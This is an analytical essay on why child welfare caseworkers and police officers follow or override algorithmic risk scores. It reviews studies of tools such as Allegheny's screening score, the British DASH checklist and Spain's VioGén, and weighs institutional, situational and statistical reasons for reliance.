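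An agency is better placed than a screener to test a tool, since it can match old scores to later court records. But it also lacks evidence about cases nobody investigated, and "we tested it" may mean only that the vendor supplied an accuracy figure or that the software ran without faults.

Agencies also have reasons to adopt a tool that have little to do with its accuracy. Saxena and Guha's (2023) *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, which draws on a two-year ethnography at a child welfare agency, describes American agencies with too little money, heavy workloads and high staff turnover, which hope that algorithms will let them do more with less. More grant money is available to agencies that invest in innovative programmes and new data systems. The press criticises agencies for harm to children they remove and for the deaths of children they leave at home, which adds to the pressure to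 adopt something that looks objective. A director could sensibly adopt a tool for these reasons without knowing whether it forecasts anything. Wanting consistent decisions is a respectable motive too, but a tool can make screeners' decisions more consistent without making them more accurate.

Some agencies withdraw tools. Saxena and Guha cite a 2021 survey in which 26 American states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare and 11 were using it. Los Angeles County and Illinois had shut down their programmes after evidence of poor results and racial bias, and Oregon followed in June 2022. A tool's continued use is therefore some evidence in its favour, provided somebody has examined it closely enough to find any reason for dropping it.

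Managers may also misjudge how well a tool works because their staff make up for its faults. Saxena and Guha found caseworkers doing "repair work", extra work to restore procedures and decisions that an algorithm had disrupted. If managers see only the finished cases, they may credit the tool with results that depended on the repairs.

A manager and a caseworker may want different things from a tool. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied four algorithms at an agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. Over eight months, they attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. They concluded that an algorithm gains collective support only if both caseworkers and the bureaucracy trust the outcome it targets. Even a manager's honest endorsement of a placement forecast might therefore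 carry little weight with a caseworker who doubts that a stable placement is the same as a good one.

### DASH and the forces that kept it

British police forces' use of the DASH checklist tests the argument from institutional backing. DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking, Harassment and Honour-based violence) has 27 questions, such as whether the incident caused an injury, that help officers judge whether a victim faces further violence. It is simpler than Allegheny's tool, and its results depend more on the person filling it in. Police forces, social workers and others had relied on it for more than 15 years by August 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025). An officer could have taken that long official use as a sign that the tool was accurate.

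The evidence for the tool itself was much weaker. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study to support its claim that DASH has little predictive validity, meaning that its gradings are a poor guide to who will come to harm. In Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks*, an academic notes that some critics say nobody properly evaluated DASH before its formal adoption. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* acknowledges that a 2015 review by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, found that first responders applied DASH inconsistently.

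The Centre for Economic Performance, a research centre at the London School of Economics, reports an inspectorate's finding that some forces graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk while others graded more than 80% that way. If two such forces had 100 cases each and the same true share of high-risk cases, they must have misgraded at least 70 of the 200 cases between them, whatever that share was. Differences in local caseloads could explain part of the gap, but would have to be enormous to explain all of it.

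In 2022 the College recommended that forces switch to a new questionnaire, the Domestic Abuse Risk Assessment (DARA), though some reports attribute the recommendation to the police chiefs' council. Three years later, 20 of the 39 forces that answered a BBC freedom-of-information request were still using DASH, according to *Dash assessment failures* in Today's Family Lawyer. Officers in those forces received conflicting signals, because their employers still gave them a form that their profession's standards body had advised replacing.

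Her employer's continued use of the form was poor evidence that it worked, since a force might keep it for other reasons. *UK minister says domestic abuse risk assessment tool 'doesn't work'* (Demony and Tabahriti, 2025) reports that Jess Phillips, the minister responsible, said her instinct was that the tool did not work. The Week's *Dash* records that Phillips also said the government had to make the best of the existing system until she could replace it with something better. Changing tools is also complicated by a force's partners. When Devon & Cornwall Police moved to DARA on 30 June 2025, the support services it works with went on using DASH.

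The recommendation also doesn't establish how accurate DARA is. The College of Policing developed it from international research, interviews with survivors and the insights of frontline officers. These are good sources of questions, but they can't replace testing the answers. Jorgensen and colleagues state that DARA has better predictive validity, but the review they cite was published in 2013, nine years before the College launched DARA. An officer who changes forms on the College's advice is still largely trusting that the new one is accurate.

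### Training and colleagues' stories

Snow, in *From satisficing to artificing*, found that colleagues with the same employer and training held different views of a tool, which suggests that users' beliefs do not depend mainly on official backing. She interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services at four sites in Britain and the United States. Their tools were a dashboard of risk flags, a risk score for screening reports, and a two-page brief on each family. Five of the 13 were not yet using the tool at work, so their answers were partly hypothetical.

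Nine practitioners combined the tool's output with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". Five ignored the output and one deferred to it, and some people fell into two of these groups. Those who practised artificing usually understood the tool better, but training did not seem to be the reason, because people who had taken the same training differed greatly in what they knew.

How managers responded to complaints may have mattered more. Two practitioners knew that the dashboard's data were often out of date. One, who felt that nobody acted on her complaints, ignored the tool. The organisation had invited the other into a pilot to improve the data. That practitioner used the tool and asked partner organisations for fresh information two weeks before each meeting to make up for the outdated data. Users can reasonably take an employer's willingness to fix known faults as a good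 sign. But these are only two people, and the organisation may have picked someone for the pilot who already liked the tool.

Stories about errors counteract official praise. The practitioner who ignored the dashboard had once visited a school to discuss a child flagged as high risk and learned that the child had died. She was right to remember this, because it was good evidence that the records were out of date.

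Snow also gave practitioners a fictional case in which a tool rated a boy as low risk apart from his poor school attendance. They read that colleagues had closed an almost identical case the week before and that the child in it was being abused. Several said they would now be more careful. Snow interprets this as recall bias, the tendency to give too much weight to an example that comes easily to mind, though she says she cannot rule out that the practitioners were updating rationally.

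How much such a story should count depends on how it reached the listener. If an office has 20 screeners who each see 1,000 scores a year, a tool that wrongly reassures them once in 1,000 cases will produce 20 failures a year, and one that does so once in 100 will produce 200. People retell only the most shocking failures, so a new recruit might hear four or five stories with either tool and have little idea which one her office uses. Snow's vignette is different because the earlier case closely resembled the new one. A tool that misjudged one such child may well misjudge the next, so extra caution seems more reasonable than the word "bias" suggests.

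### The Dutch benefits scandal

Everyone hears about a public scandal, such as the one over childcare benefits in the Netherlands. The Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to select benefit claims for scrutiny. Officials wrongly accused large numbers of families of fraud, and many of these families were of foreign descent. A parliamentary report appeared in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021.

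The next month, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran a survey experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, after running it on two samples of ordinary citizens. Participants played members of a school board who had to end the contract of one of three teachers. They saw a short written evaluation from the personnel department for each teacher and a score from 1 to 10, which supposedly predicted performance with 95% accuracy. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to follow. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that human consultants had.

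| Participants | Dismissed the lowest scorer when an algorithm gave the score | Dismissed the lowest scorer when consultants gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,509 citizens, early 2020 | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| The 498 of these civil servants who did not know that public bodies used algorithms | 6.9% | 8.8% |

Citizens treated the algorithm and the consultants alike. Civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants, and a third of the civil servants mentioned the benefits scandal when asked for an example of a public-sector algorithm. Among civil servants unfamiliar with such algorithms, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal probably made civil servants warier.

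This is plausible, but the comparison between the two groups of civil servants is weak. If the unfamiliar respondents were split evenly between the two versions, the table implies that the familiar ones followed the algorithm about 3.6% of the time and followed the consultants about 8.5% of the time. This gap is larger than the one among unfamiliar respondents, but so few people followed any score that the difference between the gaps could easily be chance. The researchers also didn't survey civil servants before the scandal, so civil servants may have been warier than citizens all along.

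A second result fits the explanation better. In one of the citizen samples, participants dismissed the lowest scorer more often when she had a Moroccan surname than when she had a Dutch one (12.3% against 8.6%). Civil servants did the opposite (5.0% against 8.3%), whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. Officials who had just read about discrimination against families of foreign descent might well have taken more care. They might also have wanted to look careful, since a government-owned programme ran the panel they belonged to.

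Such wariness can be justified, because a scandal about one tool is evidence of how well the government checks its tools in general. If an official used to think that her employer would deploy 10% of bad tools and now thinks it would deploy 40%, her confidence in a tool she knows nothing else about should fall from 90% to 69% in the earlier example. It should fall much less for a tool with a good independent audit.

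The claim of 95% accuracy had little effect, since at least about 80% of each group in the table dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. But the written evaluation was also official, so the experiment doesn't show that people ignore what institutions tell them about a tool.

### Rules that change decisions without changing minds

An employer can also alter reliance by changing what it costs to disagree. Suppose an officer thinks that a recommendation is wrong with probability *q*. Let *F* be the blame she expects if she follows it and it proves wrong, *V* the blame if she overrides it and it was right, and *c* the trouble of overriding. If she cares only about trouble for herself, she will override when *qF* is larger than (1 − *q*)*V* + *c*, which means when

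*q* > (*V* + *c*) / (*F* + *V*)

If an officer would be blamed equally for a mistaken override and a mistaken agreement, and overriding takes no paperwork, she overrides whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If the blame is equal but overriding requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature, and she finds getting them 40% as bad as being blamed for an error, she needs to be 70% sure the tool is wrong. If there is no paperwork but a mistaken override brings three times as much blame as a mistaken agreement, she needs to be 75% sure. In either of the last two cases, an officer who thinks there is a 65% chance that the tool is wrong will follow it, even though her opinion of the tool hasn't changed.

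Such rules can improve decisions, because a tedious form discourages officers from overriding a score on a whim. But the form also discourages correct overrides when the officer is only moderately sure.

Blame usually depends on the direction of the error. In Snow's one case of deference, the scenario had the practitioner meet a child and see no cause for concern, but the child had five risk flags. She said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects that the practitioner was avoiding risk rather than trusting the tool, and found nobody who would close a worrying case because of a low score. If a dismissed report might end in a child's death and a front-page story, *F* is very large for a high score and small for a low one. Staff may then follow high scores and reject low ones even if they think both are equally accurate.

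Instructions can also discourage reliance on a tool. One of Snow's American interviewees said that staff had orders not to base decisions solely on the tool, and Snow thinks this may be a key reason she saw so little deference to it. The orders may also have affected what staff were willing to tell an interviewer.

*Empowering Social Service with AI* (Tan, Soh and colleagues, 2025) describes how 51 practitioners at two agencies in a Southeast Asian country responded to a prototype tool. The tool used a language model to draft reports, assessments and plans, and did not produce risk scores. Practitioners worried mainly about following it too readily. One senior worker thought supervisors should keep reminding junior staff "to not be married to this assessment". Others expected meetings with clients to expose bad suggestions. But the practitioners tried the tool in sessions of an hour or less,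 and none faced a rule about departing from its advice, so their views don't show how they would act if managers counted how often they disagreed with it.

When managers monitor overrides, the records can mislead other staff about how much their colleagues trust the tool. Suppose a manager questions any officer who overrides more than 10% of recommendations, and an officer who would have overridden 15% stops at 10%, without trusting the tool any more than before. The office's records now show 90% agreement. A recruit who reads them may conclude that experienced colleagues trust the tool, when they were only avoiding a conversation with the manager.

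### What Spanish police may change in VioGén

Spain's police use a national system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system weights the answers to produce a risk level. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that women at the lowest levels may get an occasional discreet check, while those at the highest may get an alarm button or a guard at their home.

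For years, Spain's VioGén system had five risk levels: not appreciated, low, medium, high and extreme. In January 2025 the Spanish interior ministry signed *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which established a new protocol. The ministry's statistics for October 2025, *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025), list four levels, without "not appreciated", each with mandatory protection measures.

Accounts of the older system differ on whether officers could lower the risk level. A news report archived by the AI Incident Database states that they could raise it but not lower it. But del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm returned "low" and Civil Guard officers lowered the level to "not appreciated" without making further enquiries. In September 2020, a Spanish court found against the ministry over the poor protection the woman in that case had received. Any officer who heard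 of the ruling had a strong reason not to lower a level.

Officers seldom changed the risk level. The usual figure is that they kept it in 95% of cases. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) takes this figure from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas took it from a 2014 publication, so it describes practice more than a decade before the 2025 protocol. At one point Eticas also restates it as 95% of officers, which is a different claim because it implies that those officers never changed a level.

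Eticas infers that officers treat the level as more than a recommendation and defer to the system's judgement over their own. That may be true, but the figure is hard to interpret because officers can only raise the level. Suppose an officer thinks the level is right in 60 cases out of 100, too low in 5 and too high in 35. She can change only the 5, so the log will show 95 unchanged cases, as it would if she had agreed with all 95. She can also influence the level without overriding it, since she fills in the questionnaire and may have some latitude when an answer is ambiguous.

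The ministry has reason to prefer upward changes, because underestimating the risk can lead to a death. But this preference means it never learns when officers think the system overestimates the risk. The officer's form and the risk level also go to the prosecutors and judges who handle the case. A prosecutor or judge who sees that the officer left the level unchanged may mistake this for a second opinion, when the officer may have had no power to record a lower level.

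Snow mentions a 2019 evaluation in Allegheny County, which reportedly found that 39% of practitioners did not refer cases for further assessment when the tool required it. A supervisor there can change the default in either direction, and the Spanish and Allegheny tools forecast different events, so the large difference from the Spanish figure does not show that Spanish police trust their tool far more than Allegheny's staff trust theirs.

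An officer might still reason that the ministry must know whether VioGén works, since it holds far more data than she does. The Markup quotes a researcher who calls the published studies relatively positive, but Eticas points out that most of them came from people who helped develop the system or have ties to the ministry or the police. Developers can do honest tests, and they may be the only people with the records, but they also decide what to publish. The ministry never took up Eticas' offer of a free and confidential internal audit, and The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government has released no comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness.

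The founder of Eticas told ABC News that none of VioGén's engineers ever had data on what happened to women after the system scored them. This is hard to reconcile with the published studies of the system's predictive validity, or with the follow-up assessments that police carry out. Jorgensen and colleagues note that the records lack information on interventions, so even with complete follow-up the ministry could not tell how many apparent false alarms were women whom its officers had kept safe.

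## How the case at hand and working conditions affect reliance

An officer may follow a risk score on Monday and reject one on Tuesday, even though her employer, rules and tool haven't changed. One score may be more extreme than the other, or she may feel surer of her own view, know something the records omit, have more to fear from a mistake, or have less time. Each of these can be a good reason to rely on the tool more or less, but only under conditions she often can't check.

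### Recordings from a Colorado county

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of video recordings of real meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a tool and randomly chose which teams could see its scores. Like Allegheny's tool, it scored from 1 to 20 the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. It used 460 items of data, mostly about a family's past contact with child protection and public benefits, but nothing from the new report.

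A team read the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and reached a provisional view. It opened the score only after that, and then made a final decision. The recordings therefore captured what teams thought before they saw the score.

When the score matched the team's view, the caseworkers noted the match and went on to the next report. The researchers never saw anyone question a matching score. Scores near the middle of the scale frustrated people, and one caseworker called them "useless". When a score clearly conflicted with the team's view, the caseworkers usually looked for reasons the tool might be wrong and kept their decision.

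Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a team's decision. In one, the team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, and the team contacted the colleagues handling the open case so that somebody would talk to the family.

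Across the reports, the researchers found no association between score and decision. But the sample was small, and their estimate is compatible with odds of investigation three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1, so they could have missed a moderate influence. The recordings also come from the tool's early days in one county, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would study the recordings. The caseworkers showed no sign of opposing the tool on principle, and some treated it as a guessing game.

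### Middling scores and extreme ones

One team could not decide whether the evidence justified an investigation. It opened the risk score, found an 8, and interpreted it as similarly inconclusive. Another caseworker said of a score of 12, "I don't know what that means."

The teams seem to have assumed that a score in the middle of the scale meant a mid-range risk. In Douglas County, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, while those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. The score of 8 was therefore mildly reassuring. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in another Colorado county, where the predicted risk of removal was under 0.5% at a score of 1, only 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The screens in both counties displayed these percentages, but the caseworkers discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

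A score, like an employer's decision to deploy a tool, should lead a user to multiply her odds by a ratio. For a score, that ratio is how common the score is among families where the event happens, divided by how common it is among other families. This assumes that the score is independent of what she has already considered. If the ratio is 1, she can reasonably ignore the score, because families with that score have average risk. If risk rises steeply near the top of the scale, the high scores pull the average up, so this neutral score is probably above the midpoint.

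Suppose a team investigates whenever it thinks the chance of danger is above 20%, and a moderately low score halves the odds of danger. A team that had put the chance at 25% should now put it at 14% and dismiss the report. A team that had put it at 60% should now put it at 43% and still investigate. Only a score that cut the odds to less than a sixth of their earlier value should change that team's decision. So it makes sense for a confident team to react only to extreme scores, provided that its confidence is justified. An undecided team should pay attention to weaker evidence, yet the Douglas County teams complained about middling scores on the same reports that had left them undecided.

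They had some excuse, because they had already read much of the history that the tool summarises. A team that treats the score as entirely new evidence counts that history twice. The score should change the team's opinion only to the extent that the tool weighs the history better than the team did, so the ratio overstates how much a score should matter to people who have read the file carefully.

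### Reasons for departing from a score

Some caseworkers said that the tool gave too much weight to the past. It could miss a recent crisis, such as a divorce that had set off a parent's drinking, and it could give a high score for old problems that the agency had already investigated. Others thought that particular facts, especially alcohol, raised scores too much. One team suspected that a score was too high "because of the alcohol", when the parents had reportedly been sober for two weeks.

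The third objection was that the tool lacked context. Caseworkers knew which callers they tended to believe, which parent's home a child actually slept in, and what help a family could get elsewhere. One team dismissed a report of neglect despite a score of 19, reasoning that the child did not seem malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school.

Some of these explanations were wrong about the tool. Caseworkers assumed that parents' criminal records would raise a score, but the tool did not use those records. They had also seen few outcomes, so they had little basis for saying that the tool gave history too much weight on average, though they may have had reason to think a particular family was unusual. Grimon and Mills report that most of their tool's predictive power came from past involvement with child protection.

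The tool did lack context, but what a caseworker knows about a family improves the forecast only if it is related to the outcome, it adds to what the records already show, and she gives it the right weight. For example, if 34% of all children with a score of 19 were later removed, and 30% of those whose parents had just stopped drinking, the caseworkers would have noticed a real difference that should hardly change their estimate. If the second figure were 10%, they would have been right to discount the score heavily. They had no way to find out which figure was closer to the truth.

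The caseworkers also cited missing context only when they disagreed with a score. One team attributed a surprisingly low score of 1 to the family's lack of history, but that would be an equally good reason to doubt a low score the team agreed with. This one-sided scrutiny does little harm to the decision at hand, because a team that discounted a score it agreed with would still follow its own view and make the same decision. It does more to distort the team's opinion of the tool, because the team counts matching scores in the tool's favour without examining them and treats conflicting scores as examples of the tool's failings.

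*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) provides some evidence that staff can correct a score. It examines the period when a fault in Allegheny's software made it miscalculate some scores. Among reports with the same displayed score and similar recorded characteristics, screeners investigated about 12 percentage points more often when the correct score would have been higher, but only about four points less often when it would have been lower. Screeners could see the correct data in the county's records, so they were probably responding to facts that the faulty calculation had missed. This suggests they can notice when a score is incomplete, especially when it is too low, but it doesn't show that their impressions of a caller or a household predict better than a correctly calculated score.

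A caseworker can also go against a score without doubting it. The Douglas County teams justified four dismissals by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. The child's risk of removal may well have been high, but a new investigation might have added nothing. In Grimon and Mills' county, the agency had investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year. The law also restricts what a team can do. It must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and it should not investigate a family with a long history when the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. These are among the best reasons to diverge from a score, because the tool predicts removal and the team has to decide whether an investigation is lawful and useful.

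### When a mistake would be grave

Both of the decisions that changed in Douglas County went from dismissal to further inquiry, and both concerned serious allegations. This is roughly what a careful decision-maker would do. Let *M* be the harm of missing a child in danger and *N* the harm of a needless investigation. She should investigate when the chance of danger is greater than

*N* / (*M* + *N*)

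If missing the danger would be nine times as bad as investigating a safe family, the threshold for investigating is a 10% chance of danger. If it would be nineteen times as bad, the threshold is 5%. A caseworker may therefore dismiss one family with an 8% chance of danger and investigate another with the same chance but a graver allegation, while trusting the tool equally in both cases. To an observer, she would seem to rely more on high scores and less on low ones as the allegations became graver, as she would if she feared blame for a missed case.

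People might check a score more carefully when mistakes have more serious consequences. The laboratory evidence for this comes from lay people. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's prediction and answered again, without learning whether they had been right. In the first experiment, which used data from 85 people, some participants received fixed pay. The others stood to lose 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each mistake on half of the reviews, and 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each mistake on the other half.

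People with 80 cents at stake switched from a wrong answer to correct advice more often than people on fixed pay, and were about as good at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong. People with 10 cents at stake gave up correct answers more often than the fixed-pay group. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure improved reliance, but the effect sizes were tiny, about 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. Pressure didn't improve accuracy, which was 48% or 49% in every condition, about the same as guessing. In a second experiment with 76 people, the system also highlighted the words behind its prediction, and the benefit of higher stakes was no longer statistically significant.

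Being careful could help participants only a little, because the researchers had chosen reviews so that the system was wrong about half of them, and participants had little skill of their own to spot its mistakes. Participants also risked their own money, and both kinds of error cost the same, whereas a screener risks harm to other people and regards one kind of error as much worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that pressure makes people more careful with advice, and it offers hardly any guidance on how a serious allegation affects a professional.

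### Experienced screeners and new ones

The decision on a case may also depend on who handles it. Cheng and Chouldechova compared screeners at the Allegheny hotline using 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed 11 people as senior, who had each handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 afterwards. Another 16 were junior, who had each handled at least 300 reports but had never done the job without the tool. The remaining 49 were mostly temporary staff who helped with the caseload.

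After adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor, the researchers found that each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the share of reports that senior screeners sent for investigation, and 1.1 percentage points for junior screeners. Over the whole scale, this comes to about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Seniors sent a larger share of reports for investigation at every score, but the gap shrank from about ten percentage points for the lowest-scoring families to four for the highest-scoring.

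Juniors may have relied more on the tool because they had never learned to do the job without it. But the temporary staff, who had the least practice, followed the score no more closely than the seniors did. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that this might be because temporary staff used the tool infrequently, though they could not test it. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced staff. If the data did not capture that complexity, this could explain part of the difference between juniors and seniors. Juniors might also reason more like the tool.

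Workers with long experience would have good reason to rely less on a score if that experience had made them better at forecasting. The study couldn't test this because it lacked good data on whether children were actually maltreated. It found that seniors were no better than others at compensating for the software fault. When the displayed score was too low, all three groups raised their investigation rate by 14 or 15 points on reports where the county's rules did not call for an investigation by default. Seniors had worked for years without a tool, but mostly without learning how the dismissed cases turned out.

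### Scores that appeared only in the morning

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a large county in the western United States that introduced a risk score in December 2021. Teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limitation. Staff signed up for meetings according to their own schedules, so the researchers could compare decisions made with and without the score within one agency. The researchers conclude that access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some of the remaining cases to a less intrusive form of assessment. These effects were modest and faded after the first months.

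The evidence is weaker than that summary makes it seem because the county did not assign reports to mornings and afternoons at random. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 for both groups. The researchers could not check whether this gap existed before the tool because they lacked reliable meeting times from that period.

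Their analyses also differ on which decisions changed. When teams used the score, they investigated reports labelled low or medium risk about nine percentage points less often. But facilitators chose whether to consult it, and may have done so on unusual cases. Comparing decisions by whether the score was available avoids that problem, and those estimates imply that teams investigated reports labelled high risk about five percentage points more often when they had access to it. It is therefore unclear whether the tool mainly reassured teams about low-scoring families or alarmed them about high-scoring ones.

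The screen showed a colour and a label such as "medium" next to the number. Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just above and just below each category boundary, where the underlying risk was nearly the same. Investigations rose when the colour went from orange to red, though the new colour would be a poor reason to change a decision because it reflected only a tiny difference in risk. Investigations did not jump at most of the other boundaries, and at the lowest one they unexpectedly fell. With so many comparisons, the rise at red could be due to chance.

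Several explanations could account for the fading, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Morning decisions | Afternoon decisions | How often teams consult the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff learned to judge reports as the tool does | Stay changed | Become more like morning decisions | Could rise or fall |
| The novelty wore off | Return to the old pattern | Stay the same | Falls |
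| Consulting the score became a routine step | Return to the old pattern | Stay the same | Stays high or rises |

Teams consulted the score more often over time, which is evidence against the tool's novelty simply wearing off. The increase is consistent with a routine in which the facilitator reads out the score and the team carries on as before. Staff may also have learned from the tool, because the same people could attend both kinds of meeting. If they had applied its pattern in the afternoons too, the difference between the two sessions would have shrunk even as the tool's influence grew. The researchers doubt that staff could have learned this much, since each person screened reports only a few times a month. They also have the scores that afternoon teams never saw, so they could test this directly by checking whether afternoon decisions moved towards those scores.

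Haim and Vaithianathan also suggest that the tool's accuracy may have fallen as reporting changed after the pandemic. But teams without outcome feedback would have had trouble noticing a decline unless the scores started to look strange. The fading also needs firmer evidence, because the paper gives no separate estimates for early and late months. In Grimon and Mills' trial, by contrast, the tool's benefits for children were about the same for the first three quarters of the families to enter it, though the estimates were imprecise.

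### Short meetings and heavy caseloads

Teams in the western county had an hour for up to four reports. In Douglas County, teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's history and less than three on initial discussion.

Time pressure can be a good reason to rely more on a tool. If an officer answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of cases, and a tool whose errors are independent of hers does so in 70%, she should keep her own answer when they disagree. If she has to skim the file and her accuracy falls to 65%, she will be right in only 44% of their disagreements and should take the tool's answer. But skimming also makes her less likely to notice when a score is unusually bad because an address is old or a relative is missing from the calculation.

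There is little field evidence on whether busy staff defer to risk scores. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper that uses national child protection data from 2010 to 2023, argues that workers under time pressure default to algorithmic recommendations and switch from analysing cases to checking exceptions. Agencies that adopted algorithms did not carry out more investigations, and the share of allegations they confirmed fell substantially. But those figures don't show whether individual workers followed the scores, or whether they were short of time when they did. If workers had deferred to a tool that was good at finding maltreatment, we might expect the share of confirmed allegations to have risen. The Douglas County teams also worked quickly, but they seldom deferred to the scores.

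Haduong and Smith describe a laboratory experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which lay people diagnosed imaginary aliens from lists of symptoms, with advice from an AI system. Time pressure improved how some participants used the advice, but not how most did.

A better test would compare the same staff on busy and quiet days. In the western county, when a team runs out of time on a busy day, its lead supervisor decides the remaining reports alone, but on a quieter day those reports can be held for a later meeting. Haim and Vaithianathan did not compare how closely decisions followed the score on the two kinds of day. Such a comparison would also have to separate the effect of haste from the effect of deciding without colleagues.

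## Whether workers' reliance on scores proves well placed

Frontline users never learn whether the scores were right, but researchers can sometimes find out from an agency's stored data or from hospital records. They can then check whether users followed the accurate scores and rejected the inaccurate ones. The best-known test of this kind happened by accident in Allegheny County.

### The fault in Allegheny's software

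From its launch in August 2016 until late 2017, Allegheny's tool miscalculated many scores. When a screener ran it, the software queried the county's databases, and some queries returned zero when the true figure was higher. The tool could therefore score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. Staff could still see the correct history when they looked the family up themselves.

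*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* uses this fault as a natural experiment. The researchers recalculated each score from the right data, so they had both the score staff saw and the one they should have seen. The recalculated score is "correct" only in the sense that it was calculated as intended, and it may still be wrong about the family's risk. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was.

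Staff did not rely only on the displayed scores. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and only about 30% of the others.

The tool also flagged some referrals as a "mandatory screen-in", which staff could dismiss only with a supervisor's approval. They dismissed 43% of the referrals that the software had flagged by mistake, compared with 34% of all flagged referrals.

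The evidence about flags is thin, though. A later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 10,946 referrals from the same period and adjusts for the month, the allegations and the screener. It gives these counts:

| | Should have had a flag | Should not have had one |
|---|---|---|
| Flag displayed | 891 | 41 |
| No flag displayed | 1,958 | 8,056 |

Because of the fault, 69% of the referrals that should have had a flag were missing it, but only 41 had one by mistake. With so few mistaken flags, the 43% override rate for these has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and the true rate may have been no higher than the rate for correct flags.

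The later analysis also compares the mistaken flags with similar referrals that had no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the flag, and the investigations that followed were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Neither difference met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance, but together they suggest that mistaken flags led staff to conduct some needless investigations. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because staff could override mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigate some families only because of a flag.

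Missing flags seem to have done less harm. Staff investigated referrals that should have been flagged about equally often whether or not the flag appeared on screen. This may reflect skill, or the flag may have made little difference to anyone. After the tool was introduced, the investigation rate for these referrals rose from 65% to 77%, even though most of them never displayed the flag. The researchers note that most still displayed fairly high scores, and suggest that using the tool may have made staff pay more attention to family history.

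The fault also did not affect families at random. Families whose displayed score was too low were more likely to be investigated afterwards than families with the same correct score and an accurate display. If staff had only corrected the error, the two rates would have been equal. The difference suggests that the underscored families were riskier in ways that even the correct score did not capture, and consistent with this, those whom staff investigated were more likely to receive services. Some of the apparent error correction may therefore be an ordinary response to more worrying families.

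The timing of the recalculation could also have exaggerated the result. The researchers recalculated the scores later, when the records might name a different alleged perpetrator. If an investigation led to that change, it could have raised the recalculated score and made the score originally displayed look too low. The researchers expect such changes to have had little effect on the scores.

### Visible errors and plausible ones

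The most favourable explanation of these results is that staff know enough about families to recognise a bad score, even though they never learn which scores were bad. They hear the caller's story and can read the full records, and many had screened reports for years without a tool. In the 11-to-15 range, more than half of the underscored families they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. Staff seem to have picked out families who needed help but whose displayed scores were too low.

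A sceptic would reply that staff notice an error only when it contradicts something in front of them. The Allegheny fault was especially easy to notice because it left out history that anyone could see in the file. Other errors contradict nothing the screener can see. A correctly calculated low score, a tidy file and a calm caller can all be misleading about the same child, and a screener who sees all three has no reason to look further.

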